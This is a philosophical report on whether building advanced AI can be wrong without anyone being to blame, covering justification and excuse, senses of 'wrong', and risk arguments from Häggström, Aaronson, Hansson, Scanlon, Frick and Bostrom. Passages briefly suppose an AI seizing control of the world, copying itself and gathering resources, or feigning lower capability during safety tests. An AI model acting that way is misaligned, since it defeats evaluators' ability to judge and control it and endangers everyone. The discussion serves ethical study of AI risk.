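# Whether building advanced AI can be wrong without anyone being to blame, and whether researchers ought to abstain from it

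## What does it mean to act wrongly without being to blame?

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build artificial intelligence that can do most of the intellectual work people now do. Some researchers, including some at those companies, think this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Some critics argue that building such systems is wrong because it exposes everybody to that danger and hardly anybody agreed to it. Whether they are right is a question in the ethics of risk, and moral philosophers have put a lot of effort into separating it from the question of whether the people building them are to blame.

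Ordinary speech also separates wrongness from blame. Someone can tell a friend at an AI company "you should stop" without meaning "you are a bad person". The advice is about what the friend ought to do from now on, not about her character or whether she deserves blame for the work she has already done. Deserving blame is also different from having a bad character, since decent people sometimes deserve blame for a particular act.

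In this report, advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, including superintelligence, which far exceeds them. Capability work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful, such as devising a better training method. Safety research is work whose main aim is to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, such as testing a model for dangerous behaviour before release. One project can be both, because capability work is defined by its effect and safety research by its aim. For example, a method meant to make a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it much more powerful.

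### Justification and excuse

The usual starting point is the philosopher J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956–7), which distinguishes two ways of answering an accusation of having done something bad. Someone who offers a justification admits the act but argues that it was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but argues that it isn't fair to say flatly that he did it, because somebody nudged him, say, or his hand slipped. If he is accused of dropping the tea-tray, saying that an emotional storm was about to break is a justification, while saying that there was a wasp is an excuse.

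Some pleas could be either excuses or justifications. A man who pleads provocation may mean that the other person made him so angry that he wasn't fully acting of his own accord, or that the injury entitled him to hit back. Theorists don't agree on a general account of the difference. Marcia Baron observes in *Excuses, Excuses* that both exculpate, unlike diplomatic immunity, but that it has proved hard to say how they differ in doing so. Erin Kelly holds in *What Is an Excuse?* that an excuse gives a reason why full blame would be an unfair response to a wrong, and helps to settle when compassion should temper blame.

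On a simple account, a justification makes permissible an act that would otherwise be wrong, while an excuse leaves the act wrong but removes or reduces the agent's blame. As Austin remarks, few excuses clear anyone completely. If you have broken somebody's dish, for example, your best defence may be that you were clumsy, which is itself a criticism of you.

Austin also notes that "I blame him for it" can mean two things. It can express disapproval of the act, which a justification answers, or it can hold the person responsible for an act that everyone agrees was bad, which an excuse answers. Much confusion goes away if we use "wrong" only for what the agent ought not to do, all things considered, and "blameworthy" only for agents who deserve resentment, indignation or guilt for what they did. The two judgements can then combine in four ways. The everyday cases below adapt examples from The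 Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, and the AI cases are invented to match them.

| | The agent deserves blame | The agent does not deserve blame |
|---|---|---|
| **The act is wrong** | A man takes a baby's sweet and throws it in the dirt for fun. An executive hides test results that show a model giving out working instructions for a pathogen, and releases it. | A man lets a baby enjoy a sweet that, unknown to anyone, contains poison. An engineer releases a model after careful tests; a flaw that nobody could have found makes it cause a fatal accident. |
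| **The act is permissible** | A man snatches the sweet out of spite. It contains poison, so he saves the child's life. An engineer with a grudge switches off what she takes to be a working safety filter; the filter was faulty and a sound backup takes over. | A man lets a baby enjoy an ordinary sweet. A researcher tests a model for dangerous behaviour and reports what she finds. |

However, the grid relies on an unstated choice about how to judge wrongness. The man who leaves the baby with the poisonous sweet acts wrongly only if we judge the act by the facts, which he had no way of knowing. Many people would say he did nothing wrong.

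### Three senses of "wrong"

Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, thought that both sides of that disagreement could be right, because they are using the word in different senses. The Philosophers' Magazine sets out his definitions, which run roughly as follows:

- An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew every morally relevant fact.
- It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that the world is as the available evidence gives the agent decisive reason to think.
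- It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that the world is as the agent actually thinks.

So leaving the baby with the poisonous sweet is wrong only in the fact-relative sense. If the wrapper carries a warning and the man fails to draw the obvious conclusion, his act is also wrong in the evidence-relative sense, but still not in the belief-relative sense. If there is no warning and he snatches the sweet out of spite, his act is wrong in the evidence-relative and belief-relative senses, but not in the fact-relative sense.

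Frank Jackson's case of the doctor, which *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013) quotes in full, shows how much this can matter. Jill, the doctor, has a patient, John, with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill has no way to tell which is which.

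Jackson's case has no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. A complete cure scores 10, relief 8, no change 0 and John's death −10,000. Drug A has a 95% chance of bringing relief and otherwise changes nothing, so its expected value is 0.95 × 8 = 7.6. As far as Jill can tell, B and C are each equally likely to cure John or kill him, so each has an expected value of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −10,000) = −4,995.

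| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Value on Jill's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| B | 10 | −10,000 | −4,995 |
| C | −10,000 | 10 | −4,995 |

Suppose B is the cure. Judged by the facts, Jill ought to prescribe B, and prescribing A is wrong because it leaves John worse off than he could be. Judged by her evidence, she ought to prescribe A, because B would be a reckless gamble. Now suppose Jill also misremembers a journal article and feels certain that C is the cure. Judged by her beliefs, she ought to prescribe C, which would kill him, so the right drug is different in each sense of "ought".

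On these figures, Jill would need to be more than 99.97% sure that she had identified the cure for the gamble to beat drug A. So she can't rely on the rule "do whatever is most likely to be right by the facts". She knows that drug A is not the best drug, and she should prescribe it anyway. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, makes the same point about ten miners trapped by rising water. All ten are in either shaft A or shaft B, with equal odds. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none otherwise, closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine wherever they are. Closing either of the first two saves five on average. The rescuers should close the third, though it is certain not to be the best choice by the facts.

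Mason reports that Fred Feldman rejects this lesson. He discusses a case with the same structure and insists that the doctor ought to do what would in fact be best, and Mason concedes that the example alone will not change his mind. She thinks morality requires people to account for uncertainty when ranking their options, wherever they can. The standard should be what a reasonable agent would believe, she argues, because a perfectly rational agent sets the bar too high and the agent's actual beliefs could be crazy. She also considers an objection from Holly Smith, who imagines a doctor who knows the worst outcome of each of three treatments but none of the probabilities. A colleague tells him that the treatment with the mildest worst case is not the best bet on the evidence. He now knows that a standard exists but cannot apply it, which is roughly where Jill stood with respect to the facts.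 People who cannot agree on the odds of an AI catastrophe are in a similar position.

These might not have to be different senses of "wrong". Contributors to The Philosophers' Magazine consider using a single sense, with a clause that states whether the facts, the evidence or the agent's beliefs are taken as given. They reject this scheme because a promise binds if it was made freely but perhaps not if it was made under duress, so we can't say what someone ought to do "given only" that she promised. That objection seems too quick, at least for evidence. Jill's evidence makes some complete ways the world could be more likely than others, rather than just supplying a few isolated facts, and we can ask what she ought to do given those likelihoods. Whether or not "wrong" has a single sense, anyone who calls an act wrong can say which standard they mean.

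Parfit holds that people should use the evidence-relative sense of "wrong", rather than the fact-relative sense, both when deciding what to do and when assigning blame. He considers the claim that Hitler's parents acted wrongly in having a child. This sounds absurd because it seems to blame them. In the fact-relative sense, it means only that having the child would have been wrong if they had known the consequences, which they could not have known. (His 1988 draft calls the fact-relative sense "objective" and the evidence-relative sense "subjective".)

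When critics say that building advanced AI is wrong because of the risk, the evidence-relative sense is nearly always the one they need. Mason opens with a driver who thinks of speeding through a junction at night, when there is a small chance of a fatal crash and, as it happens, no car is coming. If that is wrong, the empty road doesn't make it right. Likewise, if advanced AI turned out well, that would not by itself show that the people who gambled on it acted permissibly. (Whether the happy ending should soften the blame is the old puzzle of moral luck.)

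Whether an act is justified or merely excused also depends on which sense of "wrong" we use. A man who breaks into a house because he reasonably but falsely believes that a child is trapped in a fire acts wrongly if we judge by the facts, though he has an excellent excuse. If we judge by the evidence, he does nothing wrong and needs no excuse. "We couldn't have known" is therefore an excuse when we judge by the facts, but a claim that the act was permissible when we judge by the evidence. Two people may disagree about whether a developer "has an excuse" because they are using different senses of "wrong".

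### Clare's defence

Parfit coined the phrase "blameless wrongdoing" for the case of Clare. She is a consequentialist, so she thinks the right act is always the one with the best outcome. She can give her child some benefit or give a stranger much greater benefits, and she chooses her child out of love. By her own theory she acted wrongly, even though she knew all the relevant facts and nobody forced her.

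She says that her act deserves criticism but that she does not, and she denies that she is a bad person or should feel remorse. Her love for her child belongs to one of the best sets of motives a person could have. The world would on the whole be worse if parents felt no such partiality, so it would be wrong for her to rid herself of it, even though it led her to act wrongly.

Clare's case differs from that of the man with the poisonous sweet. He is excused because he did not know about the poison, and he would have acted differently if he had. Clare would do the same again knowing the same facts, and she thinks that she should not even resolve to do otherwise. If anything clears her of blame, it is the worth of her motive.

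The defence weakens as the stakes rise. In a second version, Clare saves her child's life and several strangers die. Her love may no longer make things go better overall, so she has to argue instead that she had no reason to foresee this when she let the love grow, and that nobody can shed a deep attachment within minutes. A good motive also doesn't always make an act right. Parfit imagines a man who saves his children's lives by letting a criminal film him in an obscene act. The criminal can then blackmail him, and to protect his career the man helps with several minor crimes. He was right to make himself open to blackmail, but each crime is still wrong.

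An engineer who believes that capability work is wrong, but stays because she is loyal to her team, might use Clare's defence. She would have to show that this kind of loyalty does enough good to outweigh what it leads her to do. That is very hard to show if she thinks the project endangers everyone alive.

Most non-consequentialists will say that Clare did nothing wrong in favouring her child over the stranger, and Parfit grants this. So the case is weak evidence that blameless wrongs are common. Excuses are much better evidence, and they don't depend on a particular moral theory.

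### Knowledge, control and ill will

An excuse usually works by showing that one of two conditions for blame fails, because the agent either didn't know what she was doing, in some relevant respect, or wasn't in control of it. Austin illustrates the difference with a pair of cases about donkeys. Your donkey and mine graze in the same field. I take a dislike to mine, aim, fire, and find that I have shot yours. That was a mistake, because I had a false belief about which animal I was aiming at. In the other case I aim at my own donkey, but the animals move as I fire and I hit yours. That was an accident, because my beliefs about the donkeys were correct but the shot went astray. In both cases I owe you an apology and probably a replacement, which suggests that excusing me doesn't cancel the wrong.

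"Knowledge" is a slightly misleading name for the condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that philosophers tend to put it in terms of awareness or belief, partly because someone who does what she believes is wrong isn't excused just because her belief fell short of knowledge. For example, an engineer who is convinced that her project is wrong isn't excused because she couldn't prove it.

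Lima and Cha (2020), in *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, apply a longer list of conditions for blame to the people who make AI systems. It requires moral agency, a causal link to the harm, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. They expect trouble mainly with causation, since a system that learns for itself may break the chain between a developer's act and the eventual harm, and with knowledge, since new technology is unpredictable. They treat any adult without a mental impairment as free, which is a minimal idea of control and ignores pressure. Whether ignorance or pressure excuses AI developers depends on the details of their situation. The requirement of wrongdoing need not empty the grid's cell for blameworthy people whose acts are permissible. The man who snatches the sweet out of spite acts wrongly in the belief-relative sense, and that seems to be what we hold against him.

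*Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962) gives the best-known explanation of why knowledge and control matter so much to blame. If somebody treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident while trying to help you or out of contempt for you, but you will resent him far more in the second case. Strawson argues that this is because we care a great deal about the attitudes that others' actions express. We demand some goodwill or regard from one another, and we resent people who fail to show it. "He didn't know" and "he couldn't help it" soften resentment because they show that the injury was compatible with the goodwill we demand.

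Strawson separates pleas of this sort from pleas like "he's only a child", which are offered as reasons to stop treating someone as a fit object of resentment, for a while or altogether. Nobody excuses a chief executive or a senior engineer in that way. If they have an excuse, it must be that their part in the danger was consistent with proper regard for the people they endangered.

That is a more demanding test than "they meant no harm", because indifference and disregard count against a person as well as malice. The man who throws the baby's sweet in the dirt may have nothing against babies, but he gives the child's interests no weight. Someone could build advanced AI with sincere hopes for humanity and still be blameworthy on Strawson's account, if she had good reason to think that it put strangers' lives at risk and gave that risk little weight.

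Philosophers disagree about whether blame is an emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sorts theories into four families, which identify blame with a judgement, an emotion, a desire or intention, or a function such as protest. George Sher, for example, says we can blame Nero for the burning of Rome without feeling anything about it. But most sides have to allow that we can judge somebody blameworthy without blaming him. A criminal can see that his partner did wrong and still admire the skill of it. What an agent deserves is therefore a separate question from what anyone else should feel or say about it.

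### If "wrong" already means "blameworthy"

Some philosophers would say that wrongness and blame belong together. John Stuart Mill held that to call an act wrong is to imply that the person ought to be punished for it, if not by law then by other people's opinion, or failing that by his own conscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Allan Gibbard's 1990 book as an attempt to explain moral properties in terms of blame. Gibbard defines wrongness through the standards whose violation warrants guilt and anger. Stephen Darwall connects moral obligation to what people have the standing to demand of each other and to blame each other for not doing. If "wrong" just means "deserving of blame", then "it was wrong but she isn't to blame" looks like a contradiction.

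An act can be wrong without anyone being to blame, even if wrongness is defined in terms of blame, because the workable versions of that definition are conditional. For Darwall, an act is wrong if the agent would be to blame for doing it without an excuse. Gibbard likewise asks whether someone who broke the standard in a normal frame of mind, because he didn't care enough about keeping it, would be to blame. A glass is fragile if it would break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, an act can be one that anyone would deserve blame for doing without an excuse, even if the person who actually did it had an excuse and deserves none. Mill's formula needs the same condition, though it doesn't state one. Otherwise, a man who shot his neighbour's donkey by accident would either deserve punishment or have done nothing that called for an excuse.

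On this definition, someone who acts wrongly is blameless only if they have an actual excuse, so anyone who calls them blameless should be able to name it. Clare knew what she was doing and was free to do otherwise, so unless a good motive counts as an excuse, a follower of Darwall has to say either that she deserves some blame or that her act was not wrong. A critic might tell AI developers that their work is wrong but that he doesn't hold it against them. If he means that they deserve no reproach, he too has to name an excuse, by saying what they didn't know or couldn't help. But he may mean only that he has decided not to reproach them, which he can do whether or not they deserve it.

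## What would make it wrong to build advanced AI?

Most arguments that building advanced AI is wrong start from the risk. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with a taxi ride. You are in the back with your two closest relatives, and the bridge ahead has started to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Almost anyone would tell him to wait.

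Olle Häggström, a mathematician in Sweden who has long written about existential risk, compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. Like the driver, Altman hoped to do some good, in his case by giving millions of people a useful product. He had to weigh that benefit against the much greater harm that an AI system might do by taking control of the world and perhaps killing everybody.

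The two cases differ in at least three ways, and Häggström thinks each difference makes Altman's choice harder to defend. The passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. Eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, though the benefits are also much larger than five minutes. The driver also asked the passengers, whereas Altman did not ask the people his choice puts at risk. The point about stakes is the weakest. It holds for a single chatbot, but if later systems could cure most diseases, building them could save lives as well as endanger them.

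OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month, and no such disaster followed. As with the driver at the empty junction, the outcome doesn't settle whether the release was permissible. But it is some evidence that models of that kind are less dangerous than they might have been, so it should lower our estimate of the risk from similar models.

Häggström's argument also depends on claims that many people reject. He thinks that developers may fairly soon build a machine that greatly surpasses humans at whatever it takes to gain power. He also thinks that the machine's goals may conflict with human welfare unless developers solve the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI system the goals its makers want it to have. Someone who thinks the chance of all this is negligible won't see much resemblance to the taxi.

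### How much risk is too much?

Nobody can demand zero risk. Häggström would not object to the driver's manoeuvre if its fatal accident rate were 1 in 10³⁰, because he runs a far greater risk whenever he crosses a street. Crossing a street even carries a minute chance of starting a global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. So there must be a highest acceptable probability, but it is difficult to say what it is.

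If an AI system gives each of the world's roughly eight billion people even a one-in-a-million chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000. That is a lot to accept for one product, but it doesn't by itself make building the system wrong. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, and few people think it is wrong to make cars. We have to weigh the 8,000 expected deaths against whatever good the system will probably do.

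Häggström doesn't rest his case on this calculation either. It multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and decision theorists have never agreed on whether to trust such results. The problem gets worse if future generations count. He cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into 10 billion expected deaths. Bostrom's larger estimates assume that people colonise other galaxies or live as computer simulations. On some of those, even a risk of 1 in 10³⁰ comes to trillions of expected deaths, so this reasoning would forbid even ordinary acts such as crossing a street.

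In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed treating the limit as a matter of individual judgement. He uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for continued AI development. His own is 2%. He argues that many other things threaten humanity with extinction and that AI might save us from them. Häggström declines to give an exact figure for himself, but says it is far above 1 in 10³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages.

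Aaronson's 2% covers AI development as a whole. An executive who treated it as the limit for each new model would run a much larger risk. If every release independently carries a 2% chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% after ten releases, 60% after 25 and 49% after 35. Several companies release new models every year, so 35 releases would not take long. Keeping the total risk at 2% over 35 releases would mean limiting the risk of each to about 0.06%.

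The releases probably aren't independent. Whatever makes one model safe may also make its successor safe, in which case surviving the first few releases is evidence that later ones will be safe too, and the formula overstates the total risk. But each model may also be more capable and more dangerous than the last, which the formula doesn't account for either. Neither complication justifies an executive in considering only the next release.

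Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that they have failed to do so. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make weapons. But no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and a clever enough model could pretend to be less capable than it is. Testing also exposes staff to the model before anyone knows that it is safe. These are good reasons to doubt that tests can prove a model safe, but testing is still useful because developers can hold back a model that fails.

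He sees a precedent in the Manhattan Project, whose physicists considered whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. Their report concluded that this was very unlikely but called for further work, and the test went ahead anyway in July 1945. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not know that then. In its technical report on GPT-4, its 2023 model, OpenAI similarly concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that more research was needed. The company released the model.

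### Consent

A Faust parameter is also limited because it describes only one person's tolerance for risk. Aaronson may be willing to accept a 2% risk for himself, but that doesn't entitle him to impose it on someone who would accept only 0.1%. The natural response is that nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death without their informed consent, just as doctors may not operate without it. Altman has not met that standard, since he has asked almost none of the eight billion people concerned.

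But a right to consent is also a right to refuse. If every person affected by a project has a veto, one refusal stops it, and someone always refuses. Such a rule would have stopped most of the large projects that made people richer and healthier. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, argues that anything weaker than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because it doesn't let people opt out. Häggström accepts this and concludes that the medical idea doesn't fit engineering projects that affect whole societies.

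He asks instead for democratically legitimate collective consent. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he says we have had no such elections. In a later essay, he says a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. But the letter doesn't specify whose support counts or how to measure it. Majorities in the United States and India might disagree, for example, though the risk falls on both countries.

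It is also unclear why a majority's agreement should bind everyone else. Suppose three people in the taxi want to jump the gap and the fourth doesn't. Outvoting her doesn't make it permissible to risk her life to save five minutes. But suppose the road behind them is collapsing, so that they may also die if they stay. They can't split up, so someone has to be overruled. A vote then looks fair, whereas a veto would let one person choose which danger they all face. So whether a majority is enough depends on how bad it would be not to build advanced AI, which the two sides disagree about.

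If we accept a condition of collective consent and the risk is serious, building superintelligence is wrong at present because nobody has obtained that consent. This conclusion doesn't require a precise estimate of the risk, and it could change if the public later agreed. However, children can't vote, and people who don't yet exist can't be asked at all.

### Fair systems of risk

Hansson proposes replacing consent with fairness. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from a right that others not put us at risk, and argues that this right can be overridden. Exposing a person to a risk is acceptable, on his view, if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, you and I endanger each other when we drive, but we both get to work sooner, so neither of us needs the other's permission for each trip.

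This explains better than a simple limit on probability why ordinary risky activities are permissible. It also makes AI development harder to justify. A few people build these systems and own the companies, but everyone on Earth bears the risk. A subsistence farmer doesn't expose OpenAI's shareholders to a comparable danger in return. To make the exposure fair, developers would have to ensure that the benefits reach her, for instance through a firm arrangement to supply new medicines to poor countries. The mere possibility that somebody might share the benefits later is not a system that works to her advantage.

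Even sharing the benefits equally would leave a conflict between age groups. Suppose AI medicine gave everyone 20 extra years. A child with 70 years left would gain life expectancy only if the risk of extinction were below 1 − 70/90 = 22%. An 85-year-old woman with six years left would gain at any risk below 1 − 6/26 = 77%. At a risk of 50%, the gamble would lengthen her expected life and shorten the child's. Hansson's rule forbids that gamble unless something else compensates the child.

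The rule is incomplete because "to her advantage" needs a comparison. Advanced AI might be better for the farmer than no advanced AI but worse for her than the same technology built ten years later, after more safety research. If the fair comparison is with building it later, developers have much more to justify.

### What each person could object to

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers another way to protect individuals without giving each of them a veto. According to his contractualist theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one somebody could reasonably reject. People object on their own behalf, and many small complaints don't add up to outweigh a large one. The total of 8,000 expected deaths therefore has no weight as a total. We have to compare the strength of any one person's complaint about the risk with the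 complaints of individuals who would lose out if nobody took it.

The answer can depend on whether we judge before or after the outcome is known. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick imagines a million children who will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves all of them but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and otherwise doesn't work. If we give everyone the second vaccine, about 1,000 children will die, and in hindsight each of those deaths is a much worse complaint than a paralysed leg. But before anyone is vaccinated, the second vaccine is the better bet for every child. Frick thinks we should judge by people's prospects beforehand, since we can then justify the choice to each child in terms of her own interests.

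Judging afterwards could also forbid too much. Aeroplanes occasionally kill people on the ground, and someone killed this way has a stronger complaint than anyone who would have to give up flying, so flying would be forbidden. Scanlon originally held that the probability of a harm doesn't reduce the complaint of the person who suffers it. He tried to avoid this absurd result by saying that probability affects how much care we can reasonably demand. On that version, a developer would have to take every precaution we could reasonably ask for, and it is hard to see how companies racing to release models could claim to be doing that.

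The two standards are closer together for AI extinction than for the vaccine. Some of the vaccinated children will almost certainly die, but if an AI system will either kill everyone or kill no one, the chance that somebody dies is the same as each person's own chance. Some philosophers judge the complaints people would have afterwards, but discount them by the probability that anyone will have them. On that view, a 2% risk of extinction gives people the same complaint as a 2% risk of death does beforehand. Oddly, the view also implies that a one-in-a-million risk is harder to justify if it strikes people independently than if it would kill everyone together, because the independent risk would almost certainly kill someone. Most people would say that the risk of killing everyone is worse, which suggests that individuals' complaints don't capture everything that is bad about extinction.

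If Frick is right that a gamble should be judged before its outcome is known, developers could defend themselves by showing that the gamble is in each person's interest. Bostrom tries to show something close to that.

### A patient who will die without surgery

Bostrom did as much as anyone to make extinction by AI a serious subject, so he surprised many readers when he argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that large risks might be worth taking. He objects to comparisons with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe, while humanity is not. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. He compares us to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass. She may die during the operation. If she refuses it, her risk of dying on any given day is small, but she probably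 has only months to live.

He takes a person-affecting perspective, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. In the simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1 ÷ 0.0007, or 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x must be below 97%. If the gain is only from 40 years to 60, the limit is 33%.

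The comparison so far is between launching now and never launching. But safety research may make AI less dangerous, just as a surgeon may improve with practice, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait. During each year of delay, people who might have benefited die, but the launch may also become safer. He assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year before the launch.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth every year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and they would have had an 80% chance of seeing a successful launch, so the loss is also about two percentage points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out. The best time to launch is after 8.1 months, when the risk has fallen only to about 18.6%.

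The general formula for the best wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the initial risk, r is the continuous rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is zero or negative, it is best to launch at once. Very fast safety progress means a short wait because the work is soon done, and very slow progress often means no wait because there is little to gain. The long waits come in between, when the initial risk is high and safety improves gradually. At an initial risk of 50% with the same 10% yearly improvement, the best wait is 9.4 years.

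Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. If people value benefits 3% less for each year they are delayed, the wait in the 20% example rises to 2.6 years, because centuries of extra life lose most of their present value. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it is best to launch immediately. If, on top of both changes, people value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries, the wait is 1.1 years.

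The later models divide the wait into two parts. Before developers have the technology, safety researchers can work only on weaker systems. Once developers have it and hold it back, researchers can study the system itself, and Bostrom expects a burst of progress that then slows. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% or less in the long run. A pause is therefore most useful once developers have the technology, and Bostrom sums up the approach of developing quickly and then pausing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, if developers would normally need ten years, the initial risk is 20%, and safety improves by 5% a year in the meantime, the best plan is to get the technology immediately if possible, then pause for about 1.3 years.

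He also models tests that give imperfect information. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so a test can usually expose a terrible system but can't tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the scenario where the technology is available now, an ideal decision-maker who uses the tests waits an average of 5.05 years instead of 3.9, and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. Even with testing, the best choice in this model still carries, on average, about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

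Bostrom also argues, on egalitarian grounds, that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch. The old, the sick and the very poor have the least to lose from a gamble, and the old and the sick are also least able to wait for better odds. He rejects the view that a person has had a full life by about 70, which would favour the young and a later launch. One of his reasons is that we may undervalue extra years in old age only because they so often come with illness and loneliness.

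He thinks a badly designed pause could make things worse, though he doesn't conclude that governments should oppose every pause or adopt any particular policy. A pause might come too early and use up the public's patience. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during it, so that AI capabilities jumped suddenly when it ended. It might also shift the work to less scrupulous developers, which matters to whether it is wrong to build something that others would build anyway. He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead by taking extra precautions, though he notes that leads are currently only a few months long.

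### Is the operation worth the risk?

The one thing the surgery analogy gets right is that people who call for a halt ought to count the deaths that better medicine could prevent, which the taxi case leaves out. If superintelligence would end most disease and the risk were one in a million, Häggström's 8,000 expected deaths would equal about 70 minutes of deaths at the present rate. So the possibility that it might kill people can't alone make the case against building it.

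The numbers in the model are much less reliable. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 years of remaining life, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.8%. Most people alive now are very unlikely to die in the next few years, so the model overstates the deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three. With 0.8% in the formula, the best wait in the 20% example rises from eight months to about eleven years. That is too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Still, the short waits depend heavily on the simplifying assumption of a constant death rate.

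The models also imply that people are strangely willing to risk death. Bostrom grants that few of us would take a coin flip between doubling our remaining years and dying immediately. He corrects for this using a value from health economics, but the correction is mild. Leaving discounting aside, someone who valued years of life that way would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double her remaining years. In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but his view seems closer to how people behave.

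People also want things other than long and pleasant lives. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one reader points out that people want their children to do well and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Another reader credits this sort of objection to the researcher Jan Kulveit and thinks it is the fairest criticism. Bostrom replies that concern for children is a reason to wait, but concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry, and that AI could help people understand the world better. He accepts that his models leave out the wish for humanity to continue.

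The objection from consent is stronger. Surgeons need a patient's permission even for an operation that would clearly be good for her. Häggström notes that Bostrom writes nothing about consent and finds the omission shockingly elitist. In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom answers that the patient presumably does get the final say, and that working out the risks and benefits can help her choose. That describes his paper fairly, but it means the paper can't show that a company may go ahead and at most gives the public a reason to say yes.

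Advanced AI also isn't the only way to extend life. Several readers ask why the main models give so little attention to alternatives such as ordinary research on ageing. Bostrom agrees that progress there would justify a longer wait, and the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggest how much longer. If the technology is available now at a 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years at normal death rates. If death rates dropped at once to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or almost 15 years for people who discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%. Someone who wants to save the 170,000 people who die each day could therefore put the money into medical research first, with no risk of extinction.

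### People who do not exist yet

One reader argues that we are glad earlier generations gave some thought to us instead of reasoning like this. They too were all going to die, so by this reasoning they should have bet everything on any remote chance of immortality, and one of them would probably have ended human history. Bostrom responds that voters and governments mostly look after people who already exist, and that he worked out the consequences of caring about future generations in earlier papers. He doesn't claim that the person-affecting perspective is correct, only that it may be one part of a correct view.

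In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) distinguishes going extinct, the process that people live through and die in, from being extinct, the state that follows. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct, so humanity's disappearance would not be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children. On further-loss views, being extinct is an additional loss, because there will be no more happy lives, or no more science, art or friendship. Parfit thought that the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the catastrophe that kills 99%.

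Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, usually because life contains so much suffering, but nearly all of them condemn killing people to bring this about. David Benatar, for instance, accepts extinction only through people choosing not to have children. So a violent AI takeover would be terrible on all three views. Torres, who mostly favours an equivalence view and doubts that AI is likely to kill everyone, adds that knowing everything was ending could cause a kind of despair that ordinary disasters don't.

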